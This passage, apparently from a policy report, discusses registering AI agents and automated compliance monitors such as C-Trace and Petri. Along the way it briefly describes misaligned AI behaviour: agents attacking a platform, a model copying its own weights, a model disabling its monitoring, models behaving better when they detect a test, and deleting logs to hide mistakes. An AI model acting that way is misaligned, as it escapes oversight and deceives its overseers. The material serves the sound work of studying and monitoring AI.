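When he presented the bill, Warner cited the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the attack shows why the bill's rules on security and records matter. But the bill is better suited to dealing with dishonest shopping assistants than with agents that break into a company's servers. OpenAI's agents were part of an internal test, and no consumer had authorised them to do anything, so the register would not have covered that use of them.

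The bill was still before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation when Davis Wright Tremaine described it. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, and Warner would then have to reintroduce it. His 2019 bill to open social media platforms to competing services relied on similar ideas, and Congress never passed it.

### Access and duties

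The law can require an agent to have a code, or the code can give the agent access to something. The EU's database for high-risk AI relies on a legal duty. A company files an entry because it could otherwise be fined, and an authority has to find the companies that don't file. Warner's register relies on access. A provider would register so that its agents could use Amazon, and Amazon would have its own reasons to check the registration at every visit. Access would come with duties to users, and a provider that broke those duties could lose access.

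As Vahtras describes Estonia's code, no agent needs one and no service has to accept one. The government could make the code more attractive by requiring its own services, such as the tax authority, to admit agents that have it, while keeping registration voluntary. That would also make stolen codes more valuable, so Ansper's demand for authentication as strong as the ID card's would become more urgent.

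Access is a weak incentive to register if an agent can get in another way. Warner's bill would create a separate means of access for agents, but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it does not address agents that take over the user's browser and deal with a platform as if they were the user. Some of the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed already pass for an ordinary browser. Neither Warner's bill nor Estonia's plan would require a service to detect or block such agents. The e-resident could leave his agent unregistered and keep entering a Smart-ID code whenever Claude needed one.

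## Whether registration can be enforced

The Estonian e-resident has little reason to register his agent, because he loses nothing if he doesn't. Under a mandatory scheme, a company has to weigh the cost of registering against the risk of staying out. Let *c* be the cost of registration, *p* the chance that an authority catches an unregistered company, *F* the fine, and *L* the value of the access it would then lose, for example to banks or app stores. Registering pays when

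*c* < *p*(*F* + *L*)

Suppose registration costs a company €20,000 in staff time and legal advice, and the fine for not registering is €500,000. If the fine is the only consequence, registering is cheaper on average only when the chance of detection exceeds 20,000 ÷ 500,000, or 4%. If the company would also lose access worth €2 million, the threshold falls to 20,000 ÷ 2,500,000, or 0.8%. Adding the loss of access has the same effect as making detection five times as likely. In theory, raising the fine to €2.5 million would also lower the threshold to 0.8%, but a small company might go bankrupt before paying it, and a foreign one might never pay.

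The condition fits an honest company better than a criminal. For the telephone scammer, *c* includes everything he would lose by being traceable. If he expects to make €3 million, and registration would lead the police to him before he collected it, he will not register even if he is certain to be fined later, because the fine and the lost access come to only €2.5 million. A register can bring in companies that would rather comply at low cost than risk a penalty, but to stop the scammer, somebody has to refuse him a service he needs.

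### What gatekeeping services could check

A service that checks every agent before dealing with it doesn't have to wait for an authority to find the unregistered ones. The condition then becomes *c* < *pF* + *qL*, where *q* is the share of the valuable access that depends on showing a registration. If every service checks, *q* is 1 and the company registers to keep its €2 million of access, even if no inspector looks for it. The loss exceeds the €20,000 cost once the services that check account for just over 1% of that value. This is the main reason so many proposals rely on gatekeeping services. There are also far fewer banks and telephone companies than agents, so an authority can supervise them more easily.

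| Service | What it could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Whether an agent that orders a payment has a registration, whom it acts for, and how much it has already spent from the account | An agent that uses the customer's own login; payments outside the banking system |
| Cloud host | Who rents the computers, and whether a customer that offers agents to others has registered | What the customer runs, unless the host inspects it; models on home computers |
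| App store | Whether the developer and the AI system in the app appear in the register | What each user's agent does; websites and software from elsewhere |
| Telephone network | Whether a customer that places automated calls supplies an AI ID with each one | A synthetic voice on an ordinary line |

Banks are in the best position to enforce registration because they already verify their customers and can hold a payment before it does harm. They would only need to link each agent to a customer. Checking registration at the time of payment would also help against fraud, since a fraudster usually has to move money at some point.

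Cloud hosts matter most for large models. Arbel and colleagues consider an AI that secretly copies its own weights to a folder outside its owner's control. The copy can do nothing until somebody runs it, which takes computing power that somebody has to buy. They expect sellers of computing power to prefer registered customers, whom they can sue for payment. That preference would be an obstacle for a model that needs a rack of specialised chips, but not for a small one that runs on a laptop.

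App stores have shown that they can enforce a requirement for developers to identify themselves. EU law requires the stores to know which developers are traders, and in February 2025 Apple began removing apps from its EU store if their developers had not declared their status. Developers who depend on the store for income will normally make the declaration.

The United States uses a similar method against illegal automated calls. Telephone companies must list themselves in a database run by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and describe what they do to prevent such calls. Other companies must refuse traffic from any company that isn't listed. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies, which cuts them off without the FCC first having to collect a fine. But Americans still receive billions of automated calls a month. Many are lawful, such as pharmacy reminders, but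 illegal calls continue, partly because a company that lists itself truthfully may still carry a scammer's calls.

Gatekeepers also have reasons not to check registration. A telephone company earns money from each call it connects, and checking takes time and drives some customers away. Arbel and colleagues warn that a business may prefer not to ask, because nobody can blame it for what it didn't know. They propose making businesses jointly liable for harm when they fail to verify an agent. In 2015, Nigeria's telecommunications regulator fined the operator MTN about $5.2 billion for failing to disconnect more than five million improperly registered SIM cards. MTN eventually settled for roughly a third of that. A fine this large gives an operator good reason to check registrations, but also to disconnect lawful customers whenever it is in doubt.

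### Selective and universal requirements

Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with AI IDs instead of a universal requirement, because IDs impose costs and privacy risks and their wider effects are uncertain. The experiments would focus on services that let an AI directly affect the world. Their two main examples are large financial transactions and services for contacting people, such as telephone lines, messaging and platforms where people do small paid jobs.

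Systems without IDs could still use services, but with restrictions such as rate limits, which cap the number of requests in a given period. Suppose a messaging service lets an agent without an ID contact 20 people a day. A household assistant would rarely reach the limit, while a scammer who planned to contact 50,000 people would lose nearly all his reach. The larger the operation, the more it loses by going without an ID. The scammer could open thousands of accounts to get around the limit, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain in bulk.

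Services could also reward agents that present an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest letting these agents skip CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep out automated visitors, and requiring an ID to use interfaces built for AI. In 2024, agents worked more reliably through such interfaces than by clicking through pages designed for people. That advantage shrinks as agents get better at using ordinary websites.

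A rate limit does little when one action can cause the harm, such as a transfer of €200,000. Chan and colleagues accept that a bank could demand an ID for large sums, and they say the same of telephone access in the scam case. These examples are hard to reconcile with their general advice to keep serving systems without IDs. The most workable reading is that a service should restrict unidentified agents in most cases and refuse them only for its riskiest functions. Even then, someone could split a large transfer into many small ones, as money launderers do, so the bank would have to add up related payments.

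Arbel and colleagues favour a mandate that would cover every AI that takes significant actions in public. Agents would have to present credentials, and businesses would have to check them. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system, and presenting false credentials could be a crime.

Proponents of mandatory registration give four reasons why voluntary registration would not be enough. Accident victims never choose to deal with the agent that harms them. Some agents will lie about who they are. Some customers want anonymity on both sides, for example when they buy illegal goods. And some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with.

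These are good reasons for some legal duty, but they don't all support a universal one. A drug dealer who already risks prison is unlikely to start checking credentials because the law tells him to, but a bank that processes his payments might. A duty on banks, vehicle operators and telephone companies would therefore cover much of what worries Arbel and colleagues, without making every shop check every agent. They themselves describe a lighter version that would apply to fields such as finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and driving, much as banks have stricter identity checks than coffee shops.

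The selective approach is the better place to start. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that agent IDs are useful only if others can recognise them, and a few hundred banks can agree on a format much sooner than millions of shops. Harmful activity may move to services outside the rule, but legislators could add those services once there is evidence of the shift.

### Models that people run themselves

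The Qwen agents in the household example have no deployer to register them or issue their IDs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it at home, where an authority has almost no chance of finding it. The developer cannot recall the copies. Someone can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards and publish the result, as people have done with an open-weight model from OpenAI.

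A registration duty on the people who run such models would be nearly unenforceable, because *p* is close to zero. Their main remaining reason to register would be the access an ID gives them. If banks and telephone companies require an ID, the agents need a way to get one. Otherwise, Chan and colleagues warn, services will lock out the agents' users or push them towards the big deployers. They suggest Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues website certificates, as a possible template.

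Such a service could give an agent run from home a stable identifier that others could use to report misconduct, but a bank would still want a credential showing who the user was. Such a credential might suit a hobbyist whose agent pays bills, while an agent that only reads public web pages could do without one.

None of this would have stopped the intrusion into the contractor's network, because no gatekeeper stood between the agents and a badly secured router.

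### Foreign operators

The AI Act covers companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people use their systems' output there. Applying the law to a foreign company is easier than collecting a fine from it. If the company in the worked example has no assets within the authority's reach, *F* is effectively zero. The company would still lose the €2 million of access, so the chance of detection has to exceed 1% instead of 0.8%. Being unable to collect the fine therefore barely weakens deterrence if a foreign company values its European customers.

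Authorities can in some circumstances ask online service providers to restrict the interfaces through which customers reach an AI system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). This could work against a foreign AI hiring agent that European employers use through a cloud platform, but it would do little against a scammer abroad who has no European customers and needs only a telephone line.

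Countries could also recognise each other's registers. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the recognition of foreign companies and would require minimum standards, since an agent registered in Delaware might deal with businesses in Singapore, Germany and Brazil on the same day. Without such standards, operators would register in the country with the weakest requirements. A bank would then have to judge the quality of the register as well as the validity of the entry.

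### Borrowed identifiers and agents that pose as people

Someone who cannot forge a credential may be able to borrow one. Chan and colleagues expect some users to hesitate before lending an ID, since the borrower could ruin its reputation. That risk deters a business that has spent years building a good record, but not someone who registers an agent solely to rent out its ID. Similarly, criminals already pay people to open bank accounts for them.

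Instead of borrowing an ID, someone may be able to ask a registered agent to buy something and hand it over. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor. The shop sees a valid registration and a lawful purchase, but investigators can still trace the purchase to the registered user and question them about where the goods went.

Agents that already pose as ordinary browsers could avoid the requirement by passing as people. Chan and colleagues suggest that a service could demand an ID from any visitor who fails a CAPTCHA. They accept that software is getting better at passing CAPTCHAs and see the tests as a stopgap until people have a reliable way to prove they are human, known as proof of personhood.

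This creates a problem for the universal mandate. Arbel and colleagues say that people who act for themselves would face no new identity checks. But a shop that must check every agent has to work out which visitors are agents, and if it can't tell from their behaviour, it has to test everyone. People who chose not to use AI would then share the burden of policing it. A selective rule reduces this burden, because a bank already asks its customers to prove who they are.

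### Companies that classify themselves out

A company can stay out of a register without hiding anything if it decides that the rule doesn't apply to its product, as providers may under the AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 expert study of 106 AI uses, nearly 40% of which did not fit clearly into any risk category. The study predates the final text of the Act, so the share may now be different. Agents add new uncertainty. If an employer uses one to train staff, for example, it is unclear whether the agent counts as part of "vocational training", which the Act treats as high-risk.

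In an unclear case, a provider can in good faith choose the classification that costs less to comply with. Authorities may re-examine a system that its provider considers low-risk, and can demand documents and inspect premises, but they need staff to do this. The EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, and only two of its six units deal with enforcing the rules for agents. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI proposed a staff of 200 to implement the AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues also report that technical posts at the AI Office pay $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. The office is therefore likely to struggle to hire people who can tell a wrong classification from a defensible one.

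### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, leaves companies to decide whether it applies to them. It covers software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers must have the software independently audited for racial and gender bias every year, post the results online and notify candidates. Two employers with the same software can have different duties, because the law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor.

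In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The study could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer without a report might not use such software, or might have decided that its software played too small a role for the law to apply. It might also have commissioned an audit and kept the results private, or posted them somewhere hard to find. *Null Compliance* calls this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the companies that comply but not the ones that are required to and don't. The city made this worse by not creating a central register of the reports. Anyone looking for them has to search each employer's website, and by early November 2024 Gerchick (2025) had found only 44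 reports, covering 116 audits, in the whole city.

Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent. The highest fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing one. A published audit that revealed bias could lead to discrimination claims for much more. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the software selected the less favoured group more than four-fifths as often as the most favoured one. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The software may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. In the compliance condition, the cost of an audit was only a small part of *c*, and the rest was the risk of being sued over its results.

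The chance of detection was also low. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

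If all 17 were real breaches, the department caught about 6% of them. That would be higher than the 4% in the worked example, but these companies had already published something the department could read. Its chance of catching a company that published nothing was probably much lower. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

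Even so, Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law led some employers to avoid the software altogether, although nobody was enforcing it. Enforcement may now improve. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained budget, staff and technical expertise. Better staffing would help the department handle complaints and read the audits, but employers still decide whether their software falls under the law.

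### Registers of government AI, drones, phones and companies

Public bodies are not necessarily better at declaring what they use. The British government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Each record explains what an algorithm does and how officials use it. By January 2025 the public website had only 33 records, although a National Audit Office survey had found 32 of 87 government bodies using AI in 2023. The requirement is government policy and carries no fines, so a department that publishes late risks little more than criticism from Parliament.

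New York City has a similar list of the algorithms its agencies use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its March list included a record number of tools. This shows that agencies are reporting more tools, but without an independent count nobody can tell what share of them is on the list.

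Compliance is easier when the manufacturer builds it in, as American drones show. Under the Remote ID rule, most drones over 250 grams must broadcast an identifier, their position and their operator's position while they fly. An ordinary buyer has almost nothing to do, because most new drones broadcast automatically and registration costs a recreational flyer $5 for three years. Owners of older drones needed an add-on device, and the Federal Aviation Administration delayed enforcement from September 2023 to March 2024 partly because these devices were scarce. The broadcasts also help only if someone uses them, and in 2024 the Government Accountability Office found that many local police forces knew little about Remote ID. AI deployers could likewise make every agent present an ID by default, but models that people run at home, like home-built drones, would not have one built in.

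Threatening to cut off access can be an effective way to get people to register, as SIM registration in the Philippines shows. People had to register their SIM cards by July 2023 or lose service, and they registered about 114 million of 168 million cards, or 68%. Many of the rest were probably no longer in use. But nobody had made sure that the information people submitted was true. That September, investigators told senators that they had registered a SIM with an identity card bearing a picture of a monkey.

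Since 2016, Britain has required companies to name the people who control them in a public register, but for years the registrar did not verify the names. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found more than 4,000 owners listed as under two years old. Compulsory identity checks began only in November 2025. An AI register that did not verify its entries would probably attract similar false ones, and a bank that relied on it would learn little about the person behind an AI agent.

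### Small developers and anonymous users

A registration cost of €20,000 hardly matters to OpenAI, but a student who expects to earn €5,000 from building an agent would give up the project. High fixed costs therefore protect large companies from competition. They can also weaken political support for a register. The US Corporate Transparency Act required some 32 million companies to report their owners, until the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025, citing the burden on small businesses.

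Legislators can exempt small developers, as New York and California do in their AI laws. But an exemption from the register doesn't help if banks demand a registration number from every agent, because the exempt developer would then need some other proof. Free registration with a short form would be simpler, and more detailed duties could apply only above a certain size or to riskier uses.

Anonymous users risk being identified as well as losing money. Someone might use an agent to ask a clinic about an abortion, or to send documents to a newspaper. Selective disclosure can hide the user's name from the clinic or the newspaper, but somebody still has a record of it, which might leak. Mexico created its first national register of mobile phone users in 2009 and abolished it within a few years, after the data turned up for sale.

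A bank that links an agent to a customer learns little new, because it already knows who the customer is. A discussion forum that has always accepted pseudonyms would have to start collecting names. It could instead accept agents without IDs and limit how often they post, which would restrain a spammer without identifying the person who sends a single message.

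## How one AI checks whether another follows a rule

A bank that knows who registered an agent still has to check whether the agent follows the rules. In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) argued that auditors, inspectors and police could no longer do this without help, because AI programs make many decisions on their own, change as they learn, and reach conclusions in ways nobody can follow. They proposed dividing AI into operational programs, which do the work, and oversight programs, or "AI Guardians", which check that the work is legal.

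In Etzioni and Etzioni's main example, a bank's AI program rejects a disproportionate share of loan applications from African Americans. The bank replies that it told the supplier not to use race or any substitute for it, such as a zip code. A court would want to know whether the bank is lying or the program learned to use race from the data, since the law punishes deliberate offences more harshly. Etzioni and Etzioni say an expert witness couldn't tell by reading the program, which keeps no record of its steps, so the court needs an "Interrogator" program.

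An Interrogator could not read missing records either. It could submit thousands of invented applications that differ only in zip code, which would show whether zip code affects the decision. But evidence of what the bank intended is more likely to be in its emails and its contract with the supplier.

Etzioni and Etzioni expected oversight programs to need only a tiny fraction of the time and money that people would, though they offered no measurements. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, a companion article from the same year, they added that an oversight program can be simpler than the system it oversees, like a household circuit breaker. A circuit breaker measures one quantity and acts at a known level. Some legal rules can be checked this way, but many lack either a single quantity to measure or a known level at which to act.

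### From a legal rule to an alert

To check whether an AI system follows a law, somebody first turns the law into criteria. The monitor collects evidence, a model or an ordinary program scores it against the criteria, and a threshold determines which scores raise an alert. A person or another model then reviews the alert.

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) uses a research prototype called C-Trace to show how the early steps can work. C-Trace monitors a shopping assistant that can look up customers, take orders, make refunds and send marketing emails. Kahani and colleagues turned four duties in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, into conditions that a program can test.

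| Duty | Condition | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The customer has already agreed to this purpose, unless it needs no consent | Sending marketing to someone who never opted in |
| Purpose limitation | The shop declared this purpose in advance | Exporting addresses to an undeclared analytics service |
| Data minimisation | The purpose requires every kind of data in the tool call | Collecting a date of birth for a refund |
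| Erasure | Nothing identifies the customer after a deletion request | Reading back a deleted customer's details |

C-Trace sits between the assistant and its tools. For each message or tool call, it identifies the kinds of personal data involved and the purpose, then checks the conditions against everything in the conversation so far. It allows the action, removes unnecessary data from it, or blocks it. A separate log records every action, including blocked ones, for a human reviewer.

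Suppose a customer writes that he agreed to marketing yesterday and asks the assistant to sign him up. The assistant may take this as consent and try to send the email, but C-Trace blocks the email because it accepts only consent found in the shop's records. A filter that checked only the email would have found nothing wrong.

The conditions are exact, but C-Trace has to infer from ordinary language which data a message contains. In tests, no attacks succeeded when this labelling was perfect, but up to 12% succeeded when Kahani and colleagues introduced labelling errors at a rate of 10%.

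Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, divide the work in a similar way. A language model labels each event, for example as "payment confirmed" or "product shipped", and a program then checks the sequence of labels against a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. The rule "do not ship the product until payment is confirmed" becomes:

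(not *shipped*) until *paid*

After each event, the program works out what the rule still requires. If *paid* comes first, the rule requires nothing more. If *shipped* comes first, the company has broken the rule, and the program can identify the event that broke it.

Another rule requires a company to pay every valid invoice eventually. No log can prove a breach of that rule, because the company might still pay later, so the program needs a third verdict for rules that are neither satisfied nor broken yet. A regulator who wanted an alert would have to add a deadline, such as 30 days. Turning a rule into criteria often means deciding something that the lawmakers left open.

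Alamdari and colleagues compared this method with language models that read the whole record and judged it. The models' accuracy fell as the relevant events got further apart and as the number of rules grew. When models only labelled events and the logic program did the judging, even small models matched or beat the most capable models working alone. This is good evidence that the method works for rules about order, but it cannot resolve disagreements about how to label an event. One of their examples requires an assistant to greet customers warmly and give its identification number before anything else. A program can easily find the number, but people may disagree about whether the greeting was warm.

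Other systems also automate writing the criteria. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes GuardAgent, in which a second agent writes checking code from a policy, and ShieldAgent, which converts policy documents into a network of rules with probabilities. This saves legal and programming work, but an error in the translation affects every verdict that follows. Most such systems have been shown to work mainly against safety attacks, each on a benchmark that its own developers introduced, so their results are weak evidence of how well they would apply a statute.

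The threshold determines how much work is left for people. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a day and a person needs five minutes to read one. Reading them all would take more than 10,000 people working eight hours a day. If a monitor reads them first and sends 1% to people, about 100 reviewers are enough. A lower threshold that sends 3% would catch more breaches but require about 300 reviewers. A more capable model could screen the alerts before people see them, provided it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first model.

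### Reading documents, questioning systems and watching actions

An *assessor* reads technical documents. For the program that ranks job applicants, it could compare the provider's documentation with the AI Act's requirements and list what is missing. An academic tool called AI Compliance Verifier works roughly this way, deriving checklists from the text of the Act and comparing them with a model's documentation.

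*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined it along with 11 other public tools, classed it as rule-based, and found that only two of the 12, both chat assistants, relied on AI. One assistant first told a user that a system was prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. An assessor that backs down like this is useless for enforcement, since companies would object to every unfavourable finding. Even an assessor that kept to its findings would check only what the provider has written, and a well-documented safeguard may not work.

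A *tester* questions the system, usually before release. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool in which one model tests another. A researcher briefly describes a scenario, and an "auditor" model acts it out, playing the user and simulating the tools that the tested model can call. In one scenario, the auditor poses as a hospital administrator. The tested model finds a memo warning that administrators will shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments, and a setting that would let it turn off the monitoring. The test shows whether the model turns off the monitoring before recommending a costly but effective treatment. If the tested model refuses to cooperate, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach.

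A "judge" model then scores the transcript on 36 default measures, such as deceiving the user. It first extracts relevant quotations and then writes its summary from them, which greatly reduced invented details. Researchers use the scores to decide which transcripts to read. In a trial with 14 models and 111 scenarios, five models took turns as auditor and as judge, so each tested model received 111 × 5 × 5 = 2,775 scores.

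Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute used a pre-release version of Petri to test that model. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool has more than 170 built-in scenarios and is now a joint project of Meridian Labs and the institute's red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses.

Petri tests for worrying behaviour, whether or not it is illegal. A regulator could write scenarios for a legal rule, but could not simply declare every score below 0.2 lawful. Anthropic warns that the overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many scenarios aren't designed to provoke the behaviour in question. The judge sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned despite specific instructions not to. A tested model may also recognise the test and behave better than it would with real users.

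A *runtime monitor* checks a system while people are using it. Anthropic has run one since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories, check users' requests and the model's answers, and can block an answer that would help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic reported in a 2025 paper that an early version increased the computing required by about 24%, and a later version adds much less. These classifiers enforce the company's own policy, but the same method could enforce a legal ban on certain content.

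Some runtime monitors also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. An agent's deletion of a log file may look like tidying up until the monitor reads reasoning that mentions hiding a mistake. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this approach as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, though it works only while the reasoning stays readable.

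### The Inspector and the Mechanic

Researchers have built language models that assess documents or logs, and separate test suites that check models and data. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) proposes combining these checks in an automated *Inspector* and connecting it to a *Mechanic*, a program that fixes the problems the Inspector finds. The paper presents a design but no working version.

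For the hiring program, the Inspector would examine the training data, the model, the documentation and the logs. If it found too many errors in the training data, it would report which dataset contained them and which provision of the AI Act they breached. The Mechanic would clean the data, retrain the model and ask the Inspector to check again. The cycle would repeat until the Inspector found no breach. If the cycle did not end, the software could pause the hiring program.

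The Inspector needs complete, up-to-date information and a way to verify what other companies supply. If a dataset is missing from its input, it may pass an unlawful system. Marino and Lane call this error a false positive because they treat a finding of compliance as the positive result. They consider it especially serious because the Mechanic then leaves the fault in place.

The provider could run the Mechanic while an auditor or regulator ran the Inspector. This would provide an outside check without giving outsiders access to the whole system. But an Inspector with limited access might report only that a dataset seemed to contain malicious records, and the Mechanic would then have to find them.

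Like other advocates of AI monitors, Marino and Lane argue that manual checks cannot keep up. They also cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's cost and reach €400,000 for some types of system. Costs that high would give providers a reason to want a cheaper method, but they are not evidence that using an Inspector and a Mechanic would be cheaper.

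The Mechanic might also find a change that satisfies the Inspector without fixing the problem, especially if it can keep trying. Occasional checks by people, or by a second Inspector that the Mechanic never deals with, would make this harder. Automatic repairs could create legal work too, because the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial change to a high-risk system, unless the provider planned for the change in the original assessment.

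### A clear rule and an open standard

The AI Act's duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI is fairly easy to check. For an agent that makes telephone calls, the criteria might be:

- a person answered the call;
- the voice said that it was an AI, clearly and at the start;
- if it did not, the fact was obvious anyway.

The second criterion has the same form as the shipping rule, since it allows no other conversation before the disclosure. An assessor could confirm that the provider had designed the disclosure into the product. A tester could place a few hundred calls in several languages and ask whether it was speaking to a human. A runtime monitor could read the opening of every transcript and alert the provider to any call without a disclosure.

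A reviewer would still need to judge a few cases. "Hi, I'm Emma, your virtual assistant" may not make it clear to everyone that Emma is an AI. On a website, the notice may appear in a banner above the chat, so a monitor that reads only the transcript would raise a false alarm. A regulator could settle most questions about wording in advance by publishing acceptable examples, and the provider could give the monitor a record of what the user saw.

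The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to identify reasonably foreseeable risks and take appropriate measures against them. One such risk is that the hiring program ranks people lower because they took time off to care for children. An assessor can check whether the provider's file lists this risk, names a measure against it and contains test results.

Suppose a tester submits 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year career break, and the program ranks the CV with the break lower in 620 pairs. Chance would give about 500. The provider adjusts the program and the number falls to 540. Whether that is good enough depends on how much further improvement would cost, whether recent experience matters for the job, and what other providers achieve. The Act sets no threshold that the monitor could apply.

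A regulator could set a numerical threshold, as American regulators did with the four-fifths ratio for bias in hiring. That would make checking easier, but providers would work towards the number and might neglect risks it doesn't measure. The word "foreseeable" causes a similar problem, because a checklist contains only the risks its author thought of. A language model can suggest others, but somebody still has to decide whether a competent provider should have thought of them at the time. For this kind of rule, a monitor is most useful for gathering evidence and pointing out gaps, such as a listed risk with no measure against it.

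Existing tools concentrate on the clearer rules. Of the 12 that Tao and colleagues examined, ten covered the Act's bans and its definition of high-risk systems, and nine covered the transparency duties. Only four or five covered each of the main requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality and human oversight. Checking these requirements takes evidence about how a company works, which a short questionnaire cannot collect.

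Tao and colleagues also ran six invented cases through the eight questionnaire tools. On average, 65% of the sentences in the resulting reports contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is justified, because how the law applies depends on facts that the tool doesn't have. Tao and colleagues suggest that a report should instead state its current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how the answer would change once the user supplied it. An AI monitor could do the same when it passes a hard case to a reviewer.

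Marino and Lane concede that grey areas could reduce the value of their design, and treat them as something to watch for. But grey areas are normal when the rule is a duty to take appropriate measures.

### Who runs the monitor

The same monitor will find different breaches depending on who runs it, because each organisation has access to different evidence.

| Who runs it | What they can see | Main cost | What confidentiality prevents |
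|---|---|---|---|
| Provider that runs its own system | Instructions, reasoning, actions and logs of every instance | Computing for each conversation, and reviewers | Reading conversations that it has promised customers not to read |
| Hired auditor | What the contract allows, often documents, a test account and some logs | A fee, usually paid by the provider | Publishing findings without the provider's consent |
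| Regulator | Documents and records it demands, and its own tests of the product | Public money and scarce technical staff | Revealing trade secrets, or routinely reading private conversations |
| Gatekeeping service | Requests that reach it, from any provider's agents | A check and a short delay for each request | Seeing the agent's instructions, or sharing customers' data freely |

A provider can observe its own agents better than anyone else can, and is often the only party with access to their full chain of thought, which many providers hide even from paying customers. But the provider also sets the monitor's alert threshold, and can raise it when there are too many alerts or when the alerts concern a profitable product. An outside check on the threshold would matter as much as one on the monitor itself.

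An auditor can do a lot without seeing inside the model. The methods of Alamdari and colleagues need only a system's inputs and outputs, so a third party can apply them to logs. The auditor then depends on the provider to supply complete logs. AI IDs could help reveal gaps. If a bank's records show 40 payments by an agent with a certain ID and the provider's log contains only 38, the auditor knows that something is missing.

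Regulators can demand evidence that a provider would rather not show an auditor, but protecting users' privacy is harder, because users may discuss their health or their debts with an assistant. Etzioni and Etzioni observe that free societies do not want the authorities to detect every offence, since most people commit a few, and that courts therefore limit what a search warrant covers. AI makes it easy to search for everything at once. They also argue that oversight programs threaten privacy less than human inspectors do, because the programs have no motives of their own. But the people who receive the results have motives, and a regulator with a million transcripts could search them for tax evasion as easily as for missing disclosures.

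The provider could reduce this risk by labeling the calls on its own computers and sending the regulator only entries such as "disclosed AI status after three seconds". The regulator would apply the rule to these labels and ask for a small random sample of recordings to check their accuracy.

A gatekeeping service doesn't need the provider's cooperation and can compare agents from many companies. A bank can enforce a customer's spending limit on its own. A telephone company, by contrast, can count an agent's calls and see how long they last, but communications law generally forbids it to listen to them, so it cannot check whether the agent disclosed that it was an AI or lied about who was calling.

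A monitor that checks the scam calls for deception would have to run either at the company that operates the voice agent or on the victim's phone. If the scammer runs the agent himself, the phone is the only option. Google already offers such a monitor on some Pixel phones, where an on-device model checks the call for patterns typical of scams and warns the user during the call.

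## How accurate AI monitors are

A phone's scam detector can miss a scam or interrupt a genuine call from the customer's bank. A monitor's *miss rate* is the share of real breaches it fails to flag, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of lawful cases it flags. The reliability of an alarm also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all checked cases that are breaches.

Suppose a monitor checks a million actions by shopping agents, of which 1,000 break a rule and 999,000 are lawful. If it misses 5% of the breaches, it catches 950. Even a 1% false-alarm rate adds 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than 9% of its 10,940 alarms are correct.

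If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*b*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Catching every breach would barely help, because still only about 9% of alarms (1,000 of 10,990) would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so about 90% of alarms would be right. As a rough guide, most alarms are right only if the false-alarm rate is lower than the base rate of breaches.

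| Breaches per million actions | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
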